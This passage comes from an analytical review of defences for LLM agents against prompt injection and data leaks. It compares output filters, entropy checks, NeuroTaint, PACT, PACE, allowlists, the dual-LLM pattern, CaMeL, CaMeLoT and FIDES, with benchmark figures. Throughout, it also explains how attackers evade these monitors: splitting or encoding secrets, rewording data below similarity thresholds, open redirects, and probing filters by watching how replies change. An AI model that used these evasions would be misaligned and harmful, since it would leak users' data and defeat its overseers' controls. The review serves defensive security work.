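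Attackers broke all 44 defenses at least once. Some got past the filters by making the model describe the characters of the secret instead of printing them, and adjusted their approach when a filter altered the reply. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that filters are likely to fail because an attacker can keep trying until something passes, while the defender can't constantly update the filter. They also found that a filter can reveal information. Some teams checked their guesses by watching whether the chatbot's reply changed, without using up a scored attempt.

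"Broken at least once" is a demanding standard, though. Only 5,461 of the 137,063 chats, or 4%, led to a successful extraction. Many defences also used instructions and decoys, so the result doesn't measure filters alone. The contestants had the advantage of talking to the chatbot directly and seeing its replies, whereas someone who plants an instruction in an email may see nothing if the attack fails. But the defenders also had an easier job than a company with thousands of customer records, because they had one short secret to protect and knew exactly what it was.

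### Flagging strings that look encoded

If a filter can't decode a string, it can block the string for looking encoded. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a long random key scores high. This lets the filter catch some encoded secrets without knowing the code. *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for secrets in web traffic, uses a default threshold of 3.5 bits per character. Lan and colleagues used a threshold of 4.0 for values longer than ten characters.

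Neither threshold would flag the account number. A string made only of digits can't score above log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and "4821077365" scores 3.12. Swapping its digits for other digits leaves the score unchanged. A four-character piece of any secret scores at most 2. Entropy checks are therefore useful for long keys and large blocks of encoded text, but they miss short numbers and split values.

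They also raise false alarms, because harmless software produces many random-looking strings. *SecretSifter* has rules to suppress several kinds, including style-sheet hashes, object identifiers and hexadecimal strings with no nearby sign of cryptographic use. An agent's calls would contain similar strings in file identifiers and meeting links. Each exemption reduces false alarms but gives an attacker a format to imitate. For instance, a filter that ignores most hexadecimal strings may also miss a secret written in hexadecimal.

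The test by Lan and colleagues provides little evidence about how well an entropy check works. With the check on, nothing reached the attacker in 30 runs, but the agent never tried to send the secret, so the check had nothing to block. With no defence, the agent tried in all 30 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the check was active. They tested the check only on whole secrets, not on split ones.

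### Pooling calls over a session

To catch splitting, a filter has to store what the agent has already sent. The simplest version joins successive calls to the same address and searches the combined text. This catches an account number sent in two consecutive halves and raises hardly any false alarms, because it still looks for all ten digits in a row.

But any text between the two halves breaks the match. The filter could instead look for the pieces anywhere in the session, but this would cause many more false alarms. Suppose it looks for the account number in pieces of four, four and two digits. In a session of ten harmless texts with 2,000 positions each, each four-digit piece would appear by chance twice on average. All three pieces would appear in about three-quarters of such sessions. The filter could require the pieces to arrive in order or in similar-looking messages, but an attacker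 could then vary the order or the messages.

Chauhan and Revankar propose a leakage budget. Their system estimates how much each reply reveals about the secret and adds up the estimates over the conversation, so it doesn't depend on finding exact pieces of the secret. At 90% of the budget it removes suspicious tokens from the reply, and at 100% it blocks the reply. This can stop a slow leak in which no single message looks alarming. But the running total never falls, so if harmless replies receive even small scores, a long enough harmless conversation will also reach the limit. Their test conversations had 20 turns, whereas an office assistant might work for the same person for months.

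The defender also has to decide where a session ends. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls both what the agent sends and when. Such an attacker could spread the pieces over several sessions or addresses. In the SaTML contest, Debenedetti and colleagues noticed a few cases of a team extracting a secret over several chats. A filter with a longer memory would catch more of these attacks but also find more chance matches. Lan and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests per session as well as comparing them. The limit restricts how many pieces can get out, but it hinders legitimate tasks that need many requests.

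None of these measures helps with the reworded medical note. It contains no encoding to undo, reads like ordinary prose and fits in a single call. To catch it, a filter would have to compare the meaning of the message with that of the original note.

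## Matching meaning and blocking values of unknown origin

A company that already runs an agent would rather improve the filter that inspects its outgoing calls than redesign the planner. The filter could compare the meaning of each call with the meaning of the data the agent has read, so that a reworded medical note still matches. Or it could block any value whose origin it can't establish, so that rewording no longer helps the attacker. Both options leave the agent loop as it is.

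### Tracing a call back to its sources

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that audits the log of an agent's run to work out which sources influenced which sinks. Its main purpose is to follow untrusted text, but it can follow private data in the same way if the developer lists the customer database as a source.

NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph, a record of where data came from. Each node is a tool call, and each link carries a label naming the original source. If the agent saves a note to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the label with the note and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note days later. This lets it follow data across sessions, unlike a filter that pools only the calls of one session.

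For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint finds the connected sources in the graph and makes up to four comparisons, starting with the cheapest.

1. It adds a random identifier to the text that each source returns, then looks for that identifier in the call.
2. It measures shared wording by dividing the length of the longest common subsequence of the two texts by the length of the shorter text. A score of at least 0.15 counts as a match.
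3. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A score of at least 0.60 counts as a match, or 0.85 for text from memory.
4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one with the call, because a single hidden sentence barely changes the embedding of a long web page.

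If all four fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call. In one scenario, a search result contains an instruction to submit everything the agent has collected to an outside address. The resulting call contains the user's research but no text from the search result, so comparing the two finds no match. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If not, it reports that the source influenced the call. This takes little compute because it doesn't rerun the agent, but the result is only a model's prediction of what the agent would have done.

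### What NeuroTaint found and missed

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Content from a source reaches a sink or influences the call in half of the scenarios but not in the rest, although the agent may use both tools there too. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini went through every scenario five times, and a detection counted only if NeuroTaint flagged at least three of the five runs.

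NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.921. Its recall, the share of the 200 real flows it found, was 0.935. The table groups those 200 flows by the evidence a detector needs to find them.

| Evidence | Flows | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 1.000 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 1.000 |
| Match with one passage of a long source | 15 | 15 | 1.000 |
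| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 0.882 |
| Influence on the decision | 40 | 37 | 0.925 |

NeuroTaint found 75 flows by their meaning, an advance on value matching, which missed every internal paraphrase in the tests by Badhe and colleagues. However, the two sets of scenarios differ.

Ten of the 13 misses were flows that NeuroTaint should have recognised by meaning. In seven, the agent had paraphrased the content several times. Two others crossed between sessions or agents, and one was a deliberately borderline case. Successive rewriting had weakened the similarity until it fell below the threshold. In the other three misses, the source had influenced the agent's decision but left little trace in the call.

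The false alarms are more worrying. Fourteen of the 16 came from scenarios in which the outgoing text only shared a topic with the source. TaintBench contains only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all of them. An office assistant may spend a whole day on one contract or customer, and most of what it writes will then resemble most of what it has read. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had involved only a shared topic, and NeuroTaint had done as well as before on the rest, its precision would have been about 0.65.

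Even 0.921 may be too high. Cai and colleagues report using a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these are the settings for the benchmark's harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the cases where it should have flagged nothing. A company checking real traffic wouldn't know in advance which cases were harmless.

A correct alarm also doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. The user's summary for the manager contains content from the supplier's email, so NeuroTaint should flag it, but something else has to decide whether the flow is acceptable. When Cai and colleagues had a second model review the 203 flagged scenarios, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the 16 false alarms. GPT-4.1-mini blocked only 126 of the real flows. But the reviewer's instructions listed topical overlap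 as a reason to call a flow safe and described the benchmark's test markers as unsafe, which probably made the task easier. The scoring also counted every real flow as one that should be blocked, so the experiment didn't test whether a reviewer would allow the manager's summary.

NeuroTaint audits runs after they finish, so it can help a company investigate a leak but can't prevent one. The audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per run, which suggests that a version could check calls before they go out. That version would have to block calls based on the same scores, so every false alarm would interrupt someone's work.

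Cai and colleagues exclude both attacks hidden in images and text that conceals information in lookalike characters. Comparing meanings also does little to detect an account number that the model has rewritten in a private digit code; only the test of influence might still catch it.

A determined attacker would also look for wordings that score below the threshold, much as Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to get past twelve other defences. Cai and colleagues fixed their scenarios before they compared detectors and report no attacks tuned to evade NeuroTaint. The recall of 0.882 was therefore measured on paraphrases that nobody had optimised to avoid detection. An attacker who can demand several rounds of paraphrasing already has a way to lower it.

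### Why FIDES scored poorly

TaintBench also includes a comparison with FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues that labels data and refuses calls that break the label rules. FIDES had an F1 of 0.522, against 0.928 for NeuroTaint. F1 combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The low score is weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents leaks. TaintBench scores a detector on whether it can tell if content from the source actually reached or influenced the sink, while FIDES restricts the paths along which that could happen, whether or not it does. FIDES flagged 106 scenarios in which nothing had flowed, and in 94 of them the source and sink had only appeared in the same run. These flags are errors for a detector, but in a system meant to prevent leaks they block tasks unnecessarily without letting data escape.

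The 92 flows that FIDES missed look more serious, but 40 of them come from four frameworks in which it flagged nothing, harmful or harmless, in 80 scenarios. This suggests that the version Cai and colleagues used wasn't properly connected to those frameworks' tools. FIDES also missed 25 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents. That is a gap for any company that discards labels when a session ends, though storing them with the saved data would address it.

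In the basic setting of InjecAgent, an older benchmark that scores unsafe actions instead of data flows, FIDES had an F1 score of 0.993 and NeuroTaint had 0.994. Another team built its own version of FIDES, which let through 32% of InjecAgent's attack calls. These results differ so much on the same benchmark that none of these figures is a reliable measure of the original FIDES.

### Reversing the default

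A value-matching filter is a blocklist, so it blocks the values it matches and lets everything else through. NeuroTaint has the same default, since a flow that scores below every threshold raises no alarm. The opposite policy, default-deny, allows a call only if the program has evidence that the call is acceptable. Rewording a value can get it past a blocklist, but under default-deny a failed match is a reason to block.

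It is hard to block values of unknown origin by default without also blocking useful work, such as the manager's summary of an untrusted email. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by judging each argument separately. Its monitor, PACT, lets the supplier's email determine the body of the message but not its recipient.

A monitor that gives one verdict for the whole call provably can't distinguish harmless uses of web content from hijacked calls. For example, one message may have a recipient from the user and a body from a web page, while another has both from the web page. Web content influences both messages, so a monitor that blocks calls for that reason also blocks the harmless first message, and one that allows web content also allows the hijacked second message.

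PACT gives every tool a contract, which assigns a role to each argument. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets. There are separate roles for commands, credentials, content such as the body of an email, selectors that pick out an object, and settings that change how a tool behaves. Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing, which means that they determine what the agent does or whom it does it to. PACT also ranks the origins of values:

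trusted constant > user's request > tool output > external text.

If the agent combines two values with trust levels τ₁ and τ₂ and sets of origins O₁ and O₂, the result gets

trust = min(τ₁, τ₂), origins = O₁ ∪ O₂.

A call can go ahead only if every argument has at least the trust level its role requires and none of the origins its contract forbids. By default, a recipient must be at least as trusted as the user's request, but a message body may come from external text.

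All this depends on knowing where each argument came from, which a language model doesn't record. PACT therefore has a resolver that takes the following steps for each value.

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that origin.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, it gets the origin of that field.
3. If it is clearly a transformed version of known values, it gets their combined origins.
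4. If the origin is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, the value gets a low-trust label.
5. For any other argument, a language model guesses the origin, and the value gets a cautious label if the model isn't confident.

Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's email disguises the outsider's address and the model works it out. The address matches nothing the user typed and nothing in the email, so the resolver reaches step 4 and gives it low trust, and the monitor blocks the message. If the hidden line had given the address openly, step 2 would have traced it to the email and the monitor would still have blocked the message, so the disguise doesn't help the attacker.

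The same caution can block legitimate work. If the user asks the assistant to write to "Anna in accounts" and it finds her address in a directory, the address is trusted less than the user's own words because it comes from a tool result. PACT's most detailed contracts allow a trusted procedure to approve such a value, but someone has to write that procedure.

### How well PACT works

When Fan and colleagues supplied correct roles and origins by hand, PACT made no mistakes in 17 scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted data. It also stopped all 25 attacks from an attacker who knew how the monitor worked. These tests confirm the rule's logic but don't cover the resolver.

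They then ran the automatic version on AgentDojo, with and without injected instructions. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 simulated user tasks, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack, and 27 attacker goals. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes.

| Model | Utility without defence | Utility with PACT | Attacks that failed without defence | Attacks that failed with PACT |
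|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 18.6% | 25 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 45.4% | 24 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

Most of the attacks failed even without a defence, so the perfect security scores are less impressive than they look. With PACT, each model resisted one to three more attacks but completed 2 to 15 fewer of the 97 user tasks. For Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, Fan and colleagues also give a security figure of 96.3%, which would mean one attack got through. PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more of the user tasks than their version of CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

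InjecAgent is a harder test of the monitor because a cautious model can't improve the score. In this experiment, every attack succeeds unless the monitor blocks the harmful call. PACT blocked all 1,598 attack calls.

The resolver is PACT's weak point. On 20 real tools, the automatic version assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct origin to 77.4%. Many mistakes only cause unnecessary blocks, because PACT treats unclear cases cautiously. But trusting a tool's output more than it deserves is dangerous, and so are systematic errors in the roles. When Fan and colleagues relabelled every target as content, security fell to 40%. Random errors did less damage, and security was still 88% with half of the roles wrong.

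PACT protects the choice of recipient and command but not the secrecy of what the agent sends. The strict default in step 4 covers only authority-bearing arguments, and the body of an email isn't one, so a reply to the supplier can still carry the account number. A contract could forbid content from the customer database, but the program would then have to recognise that content after the model had reworded it, and step 5 relies on a language model's guess for that.

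Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT's guarantee does not cover harmful text in a permitted content field or attacks that make the agent choose a dangerous tool with trusted arguments. On Agent-SafetyBench, a broader set of unsafe tasks, PACT blocked 90% of cases involving loss of property but only 65% of those involving data leaks.

### Checking the effects of a call

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) extends default-deny from a call's arguments to its effects. Its monitor derives a set of permissions from the user's request alone, so an email or a web page can't add one. Each permission has limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. Just before a call runs, PACE lists the effects the call would have and runs nine checks on each, including whether a permission covers it. It blocks any tool or argument that its descriptions don't cover. If the user asked only for a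 summary to be sent to the manager, no permission covers a message to the outsider, so PACE blocks that message whatever its body contains.

PACE also has a path check. It keeps a graph of data, tools and resources, and looks for a route from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect of the pending call. If it finds one, it must cut the route, which usually means blocking the call. Li and colleagues prove that data can't complete such a route if five conditions hold:

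1. The graph contains every step by which the data reached the call, and the program recorded each step before the call went out.
2. Every consequential action passes through the monitor.
3. The labels on protected data, untrusted data and unsafe effects are complete.
4. Each intervention really cuts the connection it is supposed to cut.
5. Nothing relevant changes between the check and the call.

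Most reworded text fails the first condition. PACE tracks a value between calls by its identifier or its exact characters, and text the model has rewritten keeps neither. When an argument matches nothing in the record, PACE adds it to the graph as new data, with no link to the private value it came from.

To make up for this, PACE searches each call for registered values in a fixed list of forms: plain text, changes of case or spacing, Base64, hexadecimal, the encoding used in web addresses, common digests (short codes computed from a value) and prefixes of a fixed length. Li and colleagues state that paraphrases, translations, arithmetic encodings and short fragments escape this search. So PACE uses default-deny for actions and recipients, but relies on a blocklist to keep reworded content secret. If the user has permitted an email to a patient's employer, that email can still include the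 reworded diagnosis.

The proof also covers a stricter version than the one Li and colleagues tested. In the tested version, the program can restore a call the path check blocked if the call passes the checks on its effects. It can also release some low-impact calls or repair a call without repeating the checks. For this version, Li and colleagues make the narrower claim that an irreversible or outgoing effect the user didn't authorise can happen only through one of those repairs, provided that the permissions and descriptions are accurate and every relevant effect passes through the monitor.

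In tests on eight benchmarks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo without a defence, the most effective of three attack types succeeded 48% of the time against Qwen, 99.8% against DeepSeek and 100% against GPT-5.6-luna. PACE reduced these rates to 0%, 5.1% and 8.1%, and lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by at most three percentage points. This was a much tougher test than PACT's on the same benchmark, where at most three of the 27 attacks worked without a defence.

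Li and colleagues also tested the parts of PACE separately on a smaller set of cases. The path check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The checks on permissions and effects, used alone, also stopped every attack, with utility at 64.6%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the path check called for an intervention in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. The agent could do useful work only because the system overruled most of these blocks, and even then its utility on the smaller set fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Default-deny is practical for recipients and actions because the user's request usually identifies them, but applying it to content severely reduces utility because an agent's job is largely to pass on text that somebody else wrote.

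Unlike Cai and colleagues, Li and colleagues also tested their monitor, PACE, against an adaptive attacker. A language model rewrote the injected text for up to 50 attempts per case and could see which calls PACE had refused and why. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases. Against PACE it succeeded in none, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.4%. The agent sometimes obeyed the attacker, but PACE blocked all 157 resulting calls, and rewording the injected text had no effect because PACE's decisions didn't depend on the wording.

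All 30 cases, however, involved goals outside the user's permissions. That is true of only 375 of the 629 combinations of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo. In the other 254, the permissions alone don't rule out the attacker's call, although one of the remaining checks might. Slack (66 of 105) and banking (84 of 144) have the largest shares of these harder combinations, and the adaptive test didn't include banking.

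### Limiting where data can go

A company can list the addresses an agent may contact and block all others, which applies default-deny without tracing data. Lan and colleagues tested such an allowlist and several other defences in the experiment with malicious web pages. They ran each defence 30 times on the same small open-weight model, with instructions to send the whole secret in one request.

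| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the operator's instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist of four domains | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Block on words such as "password" and "token" | 7 | 0 |

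The warning and the tags depend on the model to refuse, and more than half of the attacks succeeded with both in place. The allowlist worked even though the model obeyed the attacker every time, and its result is the easiest to interpret. The block on sensitive words acts only when the agent makes a call, so it shouldn't affect whether the agent tries, yet attempts fell from 30 to 7 when it was used. Something else may have differed between those runs, so the zero in that row is weak evidence that the block works.

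The allowlist test was easy because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's address that no reasonable list would include. They point out that real attackers can instead go through permitted sites by breaking into a legitimate site, taking over an abandoned subdomain, or using an open redirect. An open redirect is a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address in the link. Checking only the first address against the list would miss the redirect, so they recommend checking every address in the chain of redirects.

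An attacker can receive data through some permitted sites without breaking into them. If the list includes a code-hosting or file-sharing service, the agent can post private data to a public page there. The company could permit only its own account, but the monitor would then have to inspect the path and arguments of each request as well as the domain. A short list also doesn't suit an assistant that has to open whatever web page the user mentions.

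An allowlist has the same gap as PACT's check on the recipient, because it must permit the supplier's address if the user asks for a reply. Lan and colleagues suggest marking web content as it arrives and passing the mark to every tool argument that content influences, but they didn't build or test this. To protect the account number, the program would have to mark the customer's record too.

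## Keeping untrusted text from the planner and labelling the data

In another family of designs, the planner chooses its tool calls without reading untrusted text, such as the supplier's email. Some of these designs also label every value the agent handles, so a program can check where a customer's account number is allowed to go, even after a model has reworded it.

The main argument for these designs is that they can stop an attack without recognising it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector with a 99% success rate isn't good enough for security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* offers a related rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or a prompt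 injection. On that assumption, a developer should limit which actions untrusted text can influence and which data each action can release.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

In a plan-then-execute design, the planner writes the whole list of tool calls before the program runs any of them. For the summary that the user wants to send to the manager, the plan might be:

1. Read the supplier's latest email.
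2. Summarise it.
3. Send the summary to the manager.

The system reads the hidden line in the email during step 1, after the plan is final, so the line can't add a fourth step that emails the outsider. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as a form of control-flow integrity, meaning an attacker can't change which actions a program takes or their order. The attacker can still affect anything the plan leaves open. If the plan says only "send the summary" and a model fills in the address after reading the email, the hidden line can supply that address.

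Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data is. Summarising an email for the manager is one example. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do app is data-dependent, because the entries determine which tools the agent needs.

A plan can cover some of this uncertainty with branches the planner writes beforehand, such as "if the file is missing, search the archive". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how large such plans become. For AgentDojo tasks, the plans averaged about 52 lines of code, with five tool calls and four branches. For agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, plans from their best method averaged 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. The planner had to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other events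 it couldn't observe, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

### A planner that sees only names

A language model still has to read the email and write the summary. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving this job to a second, quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The planner can then use tools without ever reading that text. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and holds the data.

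1. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores the text under the name $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1. The controller inserts the text of the email, runs the model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The planner requests an email to the manager with $VAR2 as its body. The controller replaces the name with the summary and sends the message.

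The quarantined model may well follow the hidden instruction, but it can't send an email, and the planner, which can, never receives that instruction.

The controller has to keep both the email and its summary from the planner, because a summary can repeat an injected instruction. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before showing it to the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that searches a folder for the month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

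Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" in the same post. He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and warned that a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection. An injected summary could also persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into the attacker's website.

Some products have adopted only part of the pattern. Google has added a second model to check the actions proposed by the Gemini agent in Chrome, and cites the dual-model pattern as a partial inspiration. But Chrome's main planner still reads web pages, and Google acknowledges that this makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

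### What isolation leaves open

Google DeepMind researchers found a flaw in the dual-model pattern, and Willison explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly plans to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts those details from notes that an attacker may have tampered with. If it returns the attacker's address, the program follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

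This doesn't require a hidden instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that lists the attacker's bank account. An agent with a sound plan to pay the invoice will pay the attacker.

The quarantined model can also put private data into a message to the right recipient. Suppose the supplier emails to ask when a customer needs a delivery, and the user tells the assistant to answer from the customer's record. Following the plan, the assistant gives the quarantined model both the email and the record, then sends the model's draft to the supplier. The hidden line in the email could cause the model to include the customer's account number in the draft, written in a private digit code. The assistant would then send the encoded number to the supplier, and a value-matching filter would not detect it.

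The account number was safe in the original task because the plan never included the customer's record in the quarantined model's input. Unlike the single model in the basic loop, a quarantined model receives only the inputs that the plan specifies for that step. This limits the damage from an injection, but it doesn't help when the task needs private data and untrusted text together.

Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Data-flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of a call or the values that decide between branches. Isolating the planner provides control-flow integrity, but data-flow security also requires a check on the values themselves. Benchmarks can miss this difference. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) introduces another label-based design and compares it with CaMeL, DeepMind's successor to the dual-model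 pattern. The paper reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks in its test even with the data-flow checks switched off, so those attacks can't be used to measure how well the checks work.

### CaMeL: a plan written as code

CaMeL (2025) keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and checks a policy before each tool call. According to Willison, the designers chose Python because language models already write it well.

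A plan for the delivery question might look like this, with the customer's name and the supplier's address taken from the user's request:

```
email  = get_latest_email(supplier_address)
record = get_customer_record(customer_name)
draft  = ask_quarantined_model("Answer the question", email, record)
send_email(recipient=supplier_address, body=draft)
```

The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds. Sources record where the value came from, and Readers record who may see it. These correspond to integrity and confidentiality labels. After the third line of the program, the tags would be:

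| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| supplier_address | User | Anyone |
| email | Supplier's email | User, manager, supplier |
| record | Customer database | User, manager |
| draft | User, supplier's email, customer database | User, manager |

The draft inherits the sources of everything that went into it, and only people who may read all of its inputs may read it.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls the policy for the email tool. A CaMeL policy is itself a small Python function. It receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A suitable policy for this tool would be:

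allow if the recipient comes from a trusted source and the recipient ∈ Readers(body).

The address passes because the user supplied it, but the draft fails because the supplier isn't among its readers, so the interpreter stops the email. The policy doesn't depend on the draft's wording, so the result is the same whether the draft contains the account number in digits, in words or in a code that nobody else can read.

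The first half of the policy deals with the false recipient. The quarantined model extracted Bob's address from the meeting notes, so the address has an untrusted source. In Willison's account, the system can send the message without asking if the user already trusts the address, and can otherwise ask the user to approve it. The tags show only that the address came from a file someone else could have changed, so the user has to judge whether it really belongs to Bob.

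The second half of the policy has an obvious cost, because it would also block an honest draft that gave the delivery date and nothing else. The whole record went into the draft, and the interpreter has no way of knowing which parts the model used. A better plan would pass only the field that the answer needs:

```
draft = ask_quarantined_model("Answer the question", email, record.delivery_date)
```

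If the company has labelled delivery dates as readable by the supplier, the draft now has the readers

{user, manager, supplier} ∩ {user, manager, supplier} = {user, manager, supplier},

and the email can go out. The quarantined model never receives the account number, so the hidden line can't extract it. This works only if the database labels each field separately and the planner thinks to select the field.

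Willison points out that this design could also improve privacy. Reading an email takes a less capable model than writing the plan, so a small model on the user's own machine could do the quarantined work. The company that hosts the planner would then see the user's requests but not the emails or customer records.

The policies are the weak point in this scheme because somebody has to write and maintain them. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express rules that simple labels can't, but that the security guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, wrote that anything requiring end users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous".

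A similar separation can work between agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called multi-CaMeL, in which one agent passes trusted instructions and tool data to another through separate channels, so that the receiving planner gets the instructions without the data.

### Checking the plan before any tool runs

CaMeL checks a tool's policy only when the plan reaches that tool. A long plan can therefore read several files and query the quarantined model many times before the interpreter blocks its final step. CaMeLoT adds an earlier check, which works in four steps.

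1. It converts the program into a map of every path the plan could take, including both sides of each condition.
2. It marks the origin of each variable. Fixed text in the plan ranks as most trusted, followed by values from the user, tool output and answers from the quarantined model. A value derived from several others gets the least trusted of their origins.
3. A model checker, a program that systematically explores every state on the map, tests the plan against a list of rules.
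4. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker produces the path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes this path to the planner and asks for a new plan.

The rules use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One rule is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". Nikolaou and colleagues apply it to a plan that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address there and sends him a message. The address has the least trusted origin, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan without reading the channel.

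Such a check can't settle everything in advance. When Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, CaMeLoT fully covered 22. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT also leaves CaMeL to distinguish private values from public ones. It could catch Bob's false address, but only the runtime check on readers would stop the draft containing the account number from going to the supplier.

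CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted if it can't establish the value's origin, so it can reject safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's user tasks without attacks. Excluding 22 plans that failed to do the task under either system, the two gave the same result on 59 of the remaining 75. Seven plans succeeded only under CaMeL and nine only under CaMeLoT, mostly because CaMeL had runtime information such as reader lists.

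CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, which are hard to express in a policy that looks at one call at a time. For example, a security agent might have to get human approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. In a test of such rules, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. But Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules beyond CaMeL's capabilities, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often an agent would need it.

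SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, also checks the complete plan before it runs, but it ends the request if the plan fails, so that the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until some version passes. CaMeLoT allows retries, but their risk is limited because no tool has run yet and the feedback can't contain text from the supplier's email. A planner that is told which rule it broke could still produce a plan that satisfies the rule but not its purpose.

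### FIDES: choosing one step at a time

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, doesn't need a complete program at the start. Its planner requests one tool call, receives the result and then decides on the next call, much as in the basic loop, but FIDES hides any part of the result that would restrict what the planner can do later.

Every value has a label with two parts: an integrity level, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. The possible labels form a lattice, an ordering from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Trusted data is less restrictive than untrusted data, and a large set of readers is less restrictive than a smaller set inside it. When a model combines the supplier's email with the customer's record, the result gets the join of their labels:

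(U, {user, manager, supplier}) ⊔ (T, {user, manager}) = (U, {user, manager}).

The planner's conversation has a label too. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the conversation's. If the result's label is no more restrictive, the planner sees the result. Otherwise FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date while the subject and body stay hidden.

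This selective hiding gives the planner more to work with than the original dual-model pattern. In the summary task, it also keeps the planner's conversation trusted:

1. The planner requests the supplier's email. FIDES hides the body in a variable with the label (U, {user, manager, supplier}).
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the answer in a second variable with the same label.
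3. The planner requests an email to the manager with the second variable as the body. FIDES checks the policy and sends the summary.

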